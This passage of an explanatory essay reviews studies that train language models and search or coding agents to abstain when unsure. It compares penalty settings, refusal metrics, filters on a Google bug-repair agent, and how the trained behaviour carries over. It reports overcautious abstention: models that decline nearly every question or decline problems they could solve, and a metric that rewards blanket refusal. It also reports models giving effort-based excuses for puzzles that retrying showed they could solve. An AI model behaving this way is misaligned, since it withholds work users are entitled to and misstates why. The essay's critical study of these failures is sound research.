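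With λ = 10, the medical model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and it abstained on 99.6% of the questions. The model trained with λ = 5 answered only 7% of the questions and got 13% of those wrong, so a model of this size probably had almost no answers worth giving at λ = 10.

The model trained on the puzzles with a penalty of λ = 20 abstained every time, which was a training failure because answering could have scored higher. The model trained with λ = 10 got more than 99% of its answers right, well above the 95% needed for answering to score better than abstaining at λ = 20. It would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under that penalty, while constant abstention earns 0. The λ = 10 run nearly failed in the same way. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300.

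Moderate penalties worked better. In mathematics, λ = 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3%, while right answers fell only from 88.5% to 87.6%. With λ = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.8%, but right answers fell to 62.9%. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the model trained without a penalty was right 34% of the time on problems that the λ = 1 model tended to decline, and 75% of the time on those that the λ = 10 model tended to decline. This suggests that the λ = 10 model was mostly declining problems it could probably have solved.

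A company may want different levels of caution for different uses, but one model could not easily provide them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single mathematics model with the penalty stated in each prompt. Changing that penalty moved the model's abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with a range of 34 points across the separately trained models.

Announcing a penalty had even less effect on models without such training. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models from 2025 that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

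### Learning from a better-informed copy

A reward given at the end of a search doesn't show which step went wrong. In *KbSD*, Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026) tried to provide that information by estimating, for each training question, whether the model could answer from memory and whether its search results were good enough. The model should abstain only if neither source is reliable.

A copy of the model gets these estimates in its prompt and writes out its reasoning. The model being trained learns to reproduce that reasoning word by word without the estimates in its own prompt. It also receives ordinary rewards and loses points for refusing a question it should be able to answer.

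Feng and colleagues report an "unreliability rate" of 41% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 58% under an earlier method that used only rewards. They define this rate as 100% minus a score for right answers minus the share of refusals. Every refusal therefore counts as reliable, and a model that always refuses would score a perfect 0%. The main results don't list refusals separately, so many needless refusals may have contributed to the improvement. Feng and colleagues do say that the model rarely refused on easier sets of questions and refused much more often on harder ones.

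### Filtering instead of training

Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and use another model to filter which of its results people see. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested two such filters on a bug-repair agent at Google. One reads the bug report before the agent starts and predicts whether the agent will succeed. The other compares the agent's proposed fix with a description of what a good fix should do.

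On 174 bugs reported by people, the agent's first attempt succeeded 11% of the time. The filter on bug reports raised this to 21%. Both filters together, at their strictest setting, raised it to 53% but left only 12 bugs.

The published percentages also show that the filter on bug reports rejected most of the bugs the agent could fix. With 20 attempts at each bug, the agent could fix 47 of the 174. The filter let through 38 bugs, 17 of which were fixable, so it rejected the other 30 fixable ones. The success rate doesn't reflect these losses because it covers only the bugs that the filter let through.

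Unlike rewards, filters can't make the agent forget how to search, and a company can change the threshold without retraining anything. The same is true of search tools that report their own misses. However, Google's filters are designed on the assumption that every report describes a real bug that needs a code change. They predict whether the agent can fix the bug, so they wouldn't help with the outdated reports in FixedBench.

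*Abstain and Validate* is also one of the few accounts of what a large developer does in practice. Cambronero and colleagues say that Google used the filter in a live system, on proposed fixes for one type of crash. In their tests on 198 bugs of that type, the strictest setting raised the share of acceptable fixes from 38% to 62%.

Companies disclose much less about the rewards they use in training. Five of the seven people who wrote the AWA-RL paper work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the paper describes an experiment on an older 7-billion-parameter model, not how Alibaba trains its products.

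### Whether the behaviour carries over

Yang and colleagues tested whether their agents' learned caution carried over to two search engines that the agents hadn't used in training. On the deleted-evidence questions, the Qwen agent abstained 34 to 36% of the time and the Llama agent 52 to 60%, about as often as in the earlier tests. The results don't include abstention rates for intact evidence, so they can't show whether the agents still distinguished deleted from intact evidence as well as before.

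Changing which model wrote the false passages had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues looked at runs in which the Qwen agent had missed the true source among eight false passages. The agent abstained in 31% of these runs when the false passages came from the model that had written those used in training, and in 15% when they came from another model. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the drop.

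Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine. They trained models on short factual questions and tested them on much longer patient descriptions. With λ = 1, the model answered 54% of the short questions and 76% of the long ones, although its answers to the long ones were slightly less accurate (57% compared with 59%). Given this lower accuracy, it should have become slightly more cautious on the unfamiliar questions, but it became less cautious.

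An outside test of AWA-RL looks worse, but is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues ran the released agent on one set of deleted-evidence questions, and it never explicitly abstained. In 60% of the runs, it attempted a fifth search when the test allowed only four. Doubling the limit raised abstention to only about 0.5%. However, the agent also abstained on at most about 1% of ordinary questions, including sets on which Zhang and colleagues report much higher rates. Yang and colleagues may have tested a version with a different courage factor, or their setup may have interfered with its abstentions.

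None of these studies trained an agent to abstain in one kind of task and then tested it on code or other tools. Zhang and colleagues list tool use, mathematics and coding as areas still to test. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* gives some reason for optimism, because training with unanswerable mathematics problems also made models more willing to decline factual questions. But an agent that learned to abstain after three failed Wikipedia searches, when stopping may be reasonable, might also stop after three in a codebase, where it could have listed every file.

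### Absence or difficulty

AWA-RL's reward depends on how often the model succeeded in the past, which doesn't distinguish a missing answer from a very hard one. Suppose the developer's codebase has no session timeout, while another codebase has one in a function with the obscure name `reap_idle`. An agent that always fails at both gets the same reward for abstaining, about 0.45 with γ = 0.2, so the reward doesn't train it to tell them apart.

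Zhang and colleagues also removed every question that the model had failed in all its trial attempts, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. The model would also fail every attempt at a question without an answer, so this filter would remove those questions too. The AWA-RL agent therefore practised only on questions that it could sometimes answer. It learned which questions it was likely to get wrong, which is useful, but it never practised searching for something that was absent.

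The models in *Honesty over Accuracy* learned something similar. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 responses in which models declined to solve a logic puzzle. In 59% of them, the model gave a reason related to effort, such as the puzzle taking too long.

Asking the λ = 1 model again, for up to 64 tries per puzzle, cut the share of puzzles it declined from 19.5% to 0.5% and raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. Its "I don't know" evidently meant that one attempt had failed. Repeating the question works well for these puzzles because they all have a solution, but in a search for something that may be missing, each extra try is another chance to report a false find.

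EchoSpec comes closer to teaching an agent to report absence because the agent practises on the same question with and without the evidence. An agent that judged only how hard a question looked would abstain equally often either way. The trained Qwen agent abstained 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing, and the Llama agent 27 points more often. That difference is their response to the missing evidence, and the rest of their abstentions reflect hard questions, failed searches or general caution.

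If an agent answers differently after a passage is deleted, that doesn't prove it recognises absence, because the deletion also makes the search results worse. A passage that is present but hard to find would have much the same effect. A tester could check this with a third version of each question, in which the evidence is present but under a name that the obvious queries miss. "I did not find it" would be a fair answer whether the evidence was deleted or renamed, but "It is not here" would be right only after the deletion, and only if the agent had searched thoroughly enough to justify it.

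EchoSpec gives the agent a single word, "ABSTAIN", for all of these situations, and the other methods also use one general way of declining. Abstain-R1, a method that Mohamadi and colleagues describe, rewards a model for declining a question that the available information can't resolve, and also for correctly explaining what is missing. Training like this might teach the coding assistant to replace "I don't know" with a statement the developer could check, such as "No file in this repository sets an expiry time for sessions."
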